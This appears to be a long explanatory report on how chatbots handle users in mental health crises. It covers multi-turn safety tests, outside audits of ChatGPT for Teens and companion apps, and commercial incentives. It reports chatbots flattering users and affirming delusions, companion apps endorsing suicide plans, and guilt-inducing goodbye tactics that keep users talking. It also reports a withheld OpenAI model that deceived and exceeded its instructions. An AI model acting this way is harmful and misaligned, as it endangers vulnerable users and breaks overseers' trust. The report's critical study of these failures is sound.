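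Such scores measure a model at the start of a conversation, when its safeguards tend to be strongest. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented.

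OpenAI says parts of its model's safety training can "degrade" as a conversation grows. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long chat gives it more text written in the user's framing, along with its own earlier replies. If those replies affirmed a delusion or a bleak view of the user's life, the next reply is likely to affirm it too.

The warning signs may also be scattered. A question about medication doses can look routine unless the reader remembers what the user wrote an hour earlier, or in another chat last week. A long conversation also has more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, a 20-reply conversation would have an 87% chance of containing no failures.

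Multi-turn tests are meant to capture all this. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, policy experts wrote descriptions of imaginary users, each with a personality, a goal and tactics for reaching it. Another Claude model played the user, and a conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. The table compares results on suicide and self-harm for the single-reply and multi-turn tests. The last column shows results with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, added.

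| Model | Single replies, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

A high score in the first column doesn't mean the problem is almost solved, because that column measures whether a single reply was harmless, while the second measures whether the model behaved well throughout a conversation. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, but those extra chances probably don't explain the whole gap. At 99.3% per reply, a conversation would need more than 70 replies before its chance of passing fell to 60%. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests on harmful requests, its reviewers saw that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing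 what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The newer tests have wide margins of error. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, a result of 60% plus or minus 14 points would come from a test of only about 50 conversations. Anthropic can use a test that small to detect a serious problem, but not to tell whether Fable 5.1 is better or worse than Fable 5. The simulated users also follow a plan for a single conversation, whereas some real users talk to the same chatbot for months.

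OpenAI has developed its own tests for long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult ones. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. A 95% rate cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how often the model now responds safely. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

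The May 2026 update also addressed signs of danger spread over separate chats. A specialized model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI scored the summaries at 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they are usually right, but an error about one chat could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in the next.

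### What the 2026 system cards report

By September 2026, both companies reported much more on wellbeing than OpenAI had when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests using conversations on self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. OpenAI runs its main tests without the finished product's outer safety filters, to check that the model behaves safely on its own. It reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. Astra is not the everyday ChatGPT model, but on September 22 OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about two weeks before it started moving ChatGPT users to them.

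The same card reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance. The standards are stricter than those for adults. For example, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, on examples OpenAI chose because they were difficult.

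Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults and has no comparable set of tests for teenage users. Its mental health section covers suicide and self-harm, as well as disordered eating, but has no separate part on delusions or emotional reliance. The section is unusually specific about the model's faults. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, which might encourage someone to continue, and sometimes reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Both faults occurred within responses that discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. An overall score could easily hide such faults, and describing them is more useful to a clinician than reporting a more precise score.

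Readers can't use the cards to decide which company's chatbot is safer, because each company writes its own test conversations, policies and grading instructions. They also can't track one company's scores from card to card, because tests change and older models may receive updates. OpenAI warns that figures from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Both companies partly solve this by rerunning some older models on the current tests, so readers can compare those models within a card. Comparing companies requires someone outside them to test every product with the same questions.

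### Whether a bad result can stop a release

For catastrophic risks, OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies that tie a model's abilities to specific precautions. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards even before staff could use the model. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released it with safeguards against that use. Both models still reached the public, so in practice these thresholds usually add conditions to a release rather than cancel it.

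The consequences of wellbeing test results are less clear. OpenAI says it wants a model's underlying behavior to meet its "safety bar", but its Astra card gives no minimum score for self-harm or emotional reliance. Anthropic gives no pass mark for its suicide and self-harm tests either. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it had largely addressed by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. For Fable 5.1, it added a system prompt instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem.

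Changing the system prompt is a reasonable response, since it is much quicker than retraining a model and the scores on claude.ai suggest that it mostly works. But it protects only users of Anthropic's own chatbot. Other companies can build products on the same model without that prompt, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add comparable safeguards. This matters particularly for companion chatbots, whose makers write their own instructions.

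Even the thresholds for catastrophic risk depend heavily on judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, but that Anthropic should specify what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk. Anthropic does have to state whether a model has crossed a threshold, so critics can dispute its conclusion. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behavior, even on a tester's hunch, is harder to check, because if the company kept it by quietly delaying an update, outsiders would probably never know.

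## What do outside testers find?

In outside tests published in 2026, ChatGPT rarely helped simulated teenagers harm themselves, but it often failed to point them to a hotline or a professional. Companion apps did much worse and sometimes encouraged simulated users who were planning suicide. These tests help find faults and compare products, but they cannot measure how many real users a chatbot has harmed.

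### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it classifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised stronger safeguards on self-harm and eating disorders, more alerts to parents, more break reminders and less human-like talk.

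The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after it. For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a hotline, a professional or other medical help. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

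| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

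The institute's main finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% in the fourth row, which doesn't count advice to tell a trusted adult. With that advice included, the crisis referral rate after the launch was at least 94%. The psychiatrists had good reason to want more than that advice, since a parent may not know what to do or may be part of the problem. The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be chance, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance.

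After the launch, the rate at which ChatGPT named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Teenagers who see hotline numbers that often may stop reading them.

The institute treats five severe harms as "Red Lines" and expects a product to offer help in at least 95% of the cases that warrant it. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. Failing on any one Red Line is enough for the worst safety rating, and the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" overall. But ChatGPT had also missed the 95% threshold before the teen mode launched, so the rating doesn't mean that the teen mode made it unsafe. The rating also doesn't show whether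 teenagers would be safer with whatever they used instead.

ChatGPT generally refused to provide self-harm methods or restrictive diets, and it refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay. The institute's clinicians judged much of its advice sound, and some of it better than what it gave before the launch. For example, it refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a pediatrician.

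Other things got worse. Responses became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly every response to a crisis prompt included a question, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. In one conversation, after a tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two responses the user preferred, as part of an A/B test. The institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the teen mode from any change in the underlying model between the two rounds.

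### Disputes over alerts, friendliness and age

The institute and OpenAI disagree most sharply about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. The main tests, which used other accounts and ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other after three days. The two after the launch each arrived within an hour.

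The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded from this that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that alerts cannot work until about three hours after accounts are linked, and added this to its help pages after reviewing a draft of the assessment. The company said, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but did not report how many were in each group.

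Without that number, which could largely settle the argument, the institute's explanation is plausible but unproven. The accounts that produced alerts had probably also been linked for longer, and one of the alerts came on August 28, only three days after the second round of testing began. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, though, a parent who links a child's account during a crisis gets no alerts for the first few hours. The eating disorder alerts announced in August did not start until September 10. The institute says some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

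OpenAI's objections don't affect the results on friend-like talk. Testers sent 168 prompts from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the responses before and after the launch were mostly the same, sometimes nearly word for word. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT also named a favorite color, which seems fairly harmless, but telling a user they don't have to stop could encourage emotional reliance. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was the user's attachment to ChatGPT. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one, as Dupré reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess,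 Testing Finds* (2026).

The age prediction test was too short to show that the system fails. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that a prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals instead of a user's stated age. OpenAI also said that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test does show that a child who registers as an adult can go at least a week without the full teen safeguards.

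ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it keeps full editorial independence, and its harsh rating of a funder supports that claim. A more practical weakness is that the institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed, so readers cannot tell how consistent the scores are.

### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots in a crisis

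The institute tested one product, while in October 2026 *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues) compared six through their public apps. Five of its six authors work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the sixth works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization.

One group of outside testers divides a suicidal crisis into five stages: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning, and action. Its tests cover only suicidal thoughts and planning, because the right response changes most between those two stages. Someone with a plan needs urgent help as well as a sympathetic listener.

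A language model simulated six users with Singaporean backgrounds, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The dataset has 960 conversations of 20 turns each, ten for each combination of user, stage and chatbot. A second model, GPT-5.4, graded every reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as endorsing a suicide plan or claiming to replace professional care, and for seven protective ones. Because Character.AI lets users talk to many characters, the researchers tested three of them.

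| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Average harmful instances per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

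The companion apps did worst in the most dangerous conversations. Replika averaged 6 harmful instances in conversations about suicidal thoughts but 18 in conversations about a suicide plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. When the widow said she was about to end her life, Replika replied as if wishing her good night. The companion apps offered a crisis referral in only 17.9% of conversations about a plan, compared with 96.7% for the general-purpose chatbots. This agrees with the earlier finding that general-purpose chatbots respond better than companion apps to adolescents in crisis, although Grok is a clear exception.

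Grok's results also show that a chatbot can recognize a crisis and still handle it badly. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of conversations, but told the widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad" and invited her to come back and talk at any hour. A test that checked only for recognition or warmth would have missed this failure.

Even the best performers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each produced at least one harmful instance in nearly half of their conversations. The averages work out to about four instances per affected conversation for GPT-5.5 and three for Claude, although Liao and colleagues call the instances "isolated miscalibrations".

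Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors but did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them, so the exact numbers are uncertain, and clinicians might reject many of the individual flags. Character.AI has also barred minors from open-ended chat, so its results for the two teenage users apply only to minors who get around the ban. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gap between Character.AI and Claude.

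### Agreement and conflict with other tests

Other researchers reached similar results with different methods. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) collected 1,674 exchanges between simulated users and Replika, and found that Replika's supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behavior.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, covered more conditions. They created simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief, and instructed the model playing each user to provoke unsafe replies. In 810 conversations with nine models, Grok 4 behaved worst and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best. Newer models were generally safer than older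 ones from the same company, except for Grok. Two of the researchers have paid roles at Microsoft, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

Concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on, especially with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the chatbot continue. Its replies were then safer for at least five more turns. This supports the idea that one bad reply makes the next more likely, and suggests that a filter that catches the first one could prevent several others.

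But Weilnhammer and colleagues used the models through an API, which lets software send text to a model without going through the consumer app. The app may add its own instructions, filters and memory, so the same model can behave differently there. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations about delusions, conspiracies and similar subjects. Half went through the API and half took place in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand.

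With GPT-4o, bad behavior such as flattery or reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did worse. Researchers therefore can't simply adjust API scores up or down to predict how an app behaves. The difference may be modest on more ordinary tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang and Baumann, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API.

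The two models also differed in the app, where GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o. This is independent evidence that OpenAI's changes helped, although GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them.

### From failed tests to harmed users

To estimate how many people a chatbot harms, researchers would need to know how often people in danger talk to it, how often it responds badly, and how often a bad response leaves them worse off. Outside testers measure only how often it responds badly, usually in conversations chosen for their difficulty. Companies have records that could show how often people in danger use their chatbots. Nobody has good figures on how often a bad response leaves someone worse off.

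A high failure rate in testing can be alarming without revealing much about ordinary use. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of serious harm. In simulations with four models, a grading model judged that 37% of replies made the situation worse. Every scenario was based on a case that had ended badly, so this figure doesn't show how often replies to distressed users are harmful in general.

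Without company records, outsiders also can't resolve disagreements about real use. OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period the institute studied. That could be true even though the institute's hotline rate fell, because teenagers may raise different subjects from the ones it tested. The increase could also have come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or talking about a crisis. The rate of hotline displays per crisis conversation would help settle the question, but Fried's report does not give it.

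Test accounts also differ from real ones. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next, which also removed any effect of memory. The institute left memory on, but it sent 990 prompts about 13 conditions from one account within weeks, which no real teenager would do. None of these tests reproduces months of confiding in the same chatbot.

Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing users and found the models too cooperative, too uniform and not frustrated enough. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Both studies involved practical tasks, not emotional crises. The clinicians who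 reviewed Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations found most of them plausible, though plausible users may not be typical. Cooperative simulated users could make a chatbot look safer than it is, while those instructed to provoke failures could make it look more dangerous.

Using a model as the grader is less of a problem than it might seem, mainly because human graders often disagree. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.49 between a clinician's and the model's. Scores from either source are more reliable when averaged over many conversations than for single replies. The choice of model can also affect the results. When the researchers used GPT-5 instead of Anthropic's models to play the user and grade the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behavior rose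 from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale, still lower than any other model's score in the original test.

All these results also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had reversed. Liao and colleagues collected their conversations between May and July 2026, and by the end of October OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT twice. Researchers can at least see these replacements and repeat the test. The companion apps that performed so poorly have no public version numbers, so when an app changes, outsiders often can't tell that it's different from the one they tested.

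## Do company incentives work against safeguards?

Company incentives work against some safeguards, mainly those that make a chatbot less agreeable or make it easier for users to stop talking to it. But companies have shelved features and turned away users, and heavy use can cost a company more than it brings in.

The argument that profit conflicts with safety has four steps. A chatbot company earns more when people keep using its product. It therefore trains and designs the product to win their approval. People tend to approve of warmth and agreement, sometimes more than is good for them. When this goes wrong, users and their families bear most of the consequences. The evidence that more use raises earnings is mixed, and who bears the consequences depends partly on whether anyone sues.

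### How use becomes revenue

OpenAI came to pay more attention to how often people used its products. In early 2023 it hired a firm to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was "controversial at the time". By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

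OpenAI badly needs revenue. Newsday reported that in December 2025 the company was unprofitable and had committed more than $1 trillion to suppliers of chips and cloud computing. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) put its expected losses at $115 billion over five years.

Subscription revenue depends only loosely on use. A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and every reply uses computing power, so the heaviest users can cost more than they pay. The company mainly needs subscribers not to cancel. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that this gives it a reason to be useful, since people will pay for a tool that helps them. That is reasonable, but retention figures count people who return because they depend on ChatGPT the same as people who return because it helps them.

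Advertising ties revenue more closely to use. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads on its free and low-cost Go plans, which it says help pay for the computing those plans require. An extra conversation with a free user used to be only an expense, but now it can also bring in money. By the end of August, ads were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, they ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

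Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. A billion dollars is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, and about 4% of the $23 billion a year the company expected to lose. The sycophantic models of 2025 came before the ads, so ads can't explain them. Ads matter more for what OpenAI might do later, if they become a large part of its income.

OpenAI's ad policies keep ads out of conversations that involve emotional dependence on ChatGPT, serious mental distress, or vulnerability such as grief and loneliness. If its software recognizes these conversations reliably, OpenAI earns no ad money from them directly. But someone who confides in ChatGPT at night may ask it about vacations the next day and see an ad. The University of Sydney article calls OpenAI's early promises about ads vague and easy to reinterpret. According to Search Engine Journal, in April 2026 the company stopped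 blocking ads by default alongside medical, legal and financial advice, though it kept the block on sensitive conversations. The change shows how easily OpenAI can revise its rules, though it isn't evidence of bad faith.

### What users reward

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of user approval rewarding the wrong behavior. Users in the A/B test liked the update and were more likely to come back each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When OpenAI withdrew it, the company restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

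GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold, and ChatGPT's growth slowed. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Platformer reported that ChatGPT's use had been flat since the summer. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors in early 2026 that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities.

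These events fit the argument, but they don't prove that making a chatbot warmer attracts more users. Users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and Google was improving its rival chatbot, Gemini. The reported goal was to gain users, not to weaken safeguards, and a warm chatbot can still refuse to affirm a delusion. But a manager trying to raise daily use by 5% in under three months would have had little reason to propose a change that encouraged people to log off.

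People's approval of a chatbot can also diverge from its long-term appeal, as happened with the warm versions in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company that trains on immediate reactions could therefore produce a chatbot that people enjoy less but find harder to leave.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

When users try to leave, their wishes can conflict directly with the company's interest in longer use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share exceeded half among the longest conversations. An app can therefore often tell when someone is about to leave.

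The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. At least one such tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app was Flourish, the wellbeing app from the student trial described earlier, and none of its replies were manipulative.

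De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

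| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell (wording differed between experiments) | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
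| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The researchers traced the effect mainly to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations, about three-quarters of the people who kept talking repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

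That reply kept people in the conversation longest. The coercive and needy replies made people significantly more likely to say they would quit, but this one did not. Customers may therefore leave a company over crude manipulation but tolerate a subtler version that works better.

The effects were small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds of conversation. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they needed to leave. Nobody measured whether they came back the next day or paid for a subscription, outcomes that matter more to a company than a slightly longer conversation.

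The app tests also can't show that anyone designed the replies to be manipulative. A language model instructed to play an affectionate character might produce clingy goodbyes without being told to, and on some apps users create the characters. Flourish's results suggest that developers can avoid the problem, but a company that judges its product by time spent in the app has little reason to look for it.

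### Meta's internal documents

In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

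Meta's rules don't explain why it permitted such conversations, but current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The blogger kermit (2025) quotes this part of the Reuters story in *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)*.

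DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes more documents, which became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy had objected to letting adults have romantic conversations with characters under 18. Two months later, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions would become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

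The same documents also help Meta's defense. They indicate that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. According to a meeting summary, he wanted looser rules for reasons of choice and "non-censorship", not revenue. The state selected the documents, none of which Zuckerberg wrote, and Meta accused it of cherry-picking. The documents are good evidence that executives overruled safety staff, but weaker evidence that they did so to keep users on the app.

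Another Meta project had an explicit commercial purpose. In 2025 Business Insider reported on "Project Omni", which trained chatbots to message users unprompted. Guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor, said this would provide value for users and improve "re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. The chatbots could write only to people who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and could send only one follow-up, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. Those limits would prevent repeated pestering, but a single friendly message can still draw someone back into a conversation they had meant to end.

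### Who pays when something goes wrong

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to the hospital and three died. In a separate case involving Meta, a man with a cognitive impairment died while traveling to meet a chatbot character he believed was real, according to a Tech Policy Press interview with the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz. In cases like these, the medical bills, lost work and grief fall first on users and their families, and they don't affect the company's finances unless someone sues or customers leave.

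Companies do face some of the consequences of weak safeguards. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. After the Reuters story, Meta limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, which it called an interim measure, according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version. Character.AI, which was also facing lawsuits, gave up some of its users when it ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. These decisions suggest that scandals and lawsuits can matter more to companies than engagement, though Meta acted only after the harm had become public.

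OpenAI has also restricted the use of its technology without a court order. It knew about the risks of erotic and emotional chatbots before ChatGPT existed, because Replika was using its technology in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some colleagues thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

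In October 2025, around the time of the Code Orange, OpenAI announced that it would allow "erotica for verified adults" (quoted by Gizmodo). It planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. OpenAI shelved this adult mode in March 2026, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a company always chooses more engagement. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid another scandal.

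OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about wellbeing. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be much better at working without human help, but it had launched three other GPT-6 models in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the month after the planned launch.

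When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and revenue favored the same decision, because businesses don't want an AI agent that lies or exceeds its instructions. But a lonely person whose chatbot encourages them to keep talking may be a satisfied customer. The decision on Astra is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a chatbot that people like too much.

### When users want the warm model back

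OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and some users felt they had lost a friend. The company quickly brought the old model back. Turley had not expected the backlash, which changed how OpenAI planned to retire models, according to the introduction to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview with him that August. In October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company soon let users choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky".

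Replika users had likewise reported reactions resembling grief when the company removed erotic roleplay, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Even a company that wants to make its chatbot less intimate therefore has to expect complaints and perhaps cancellations.

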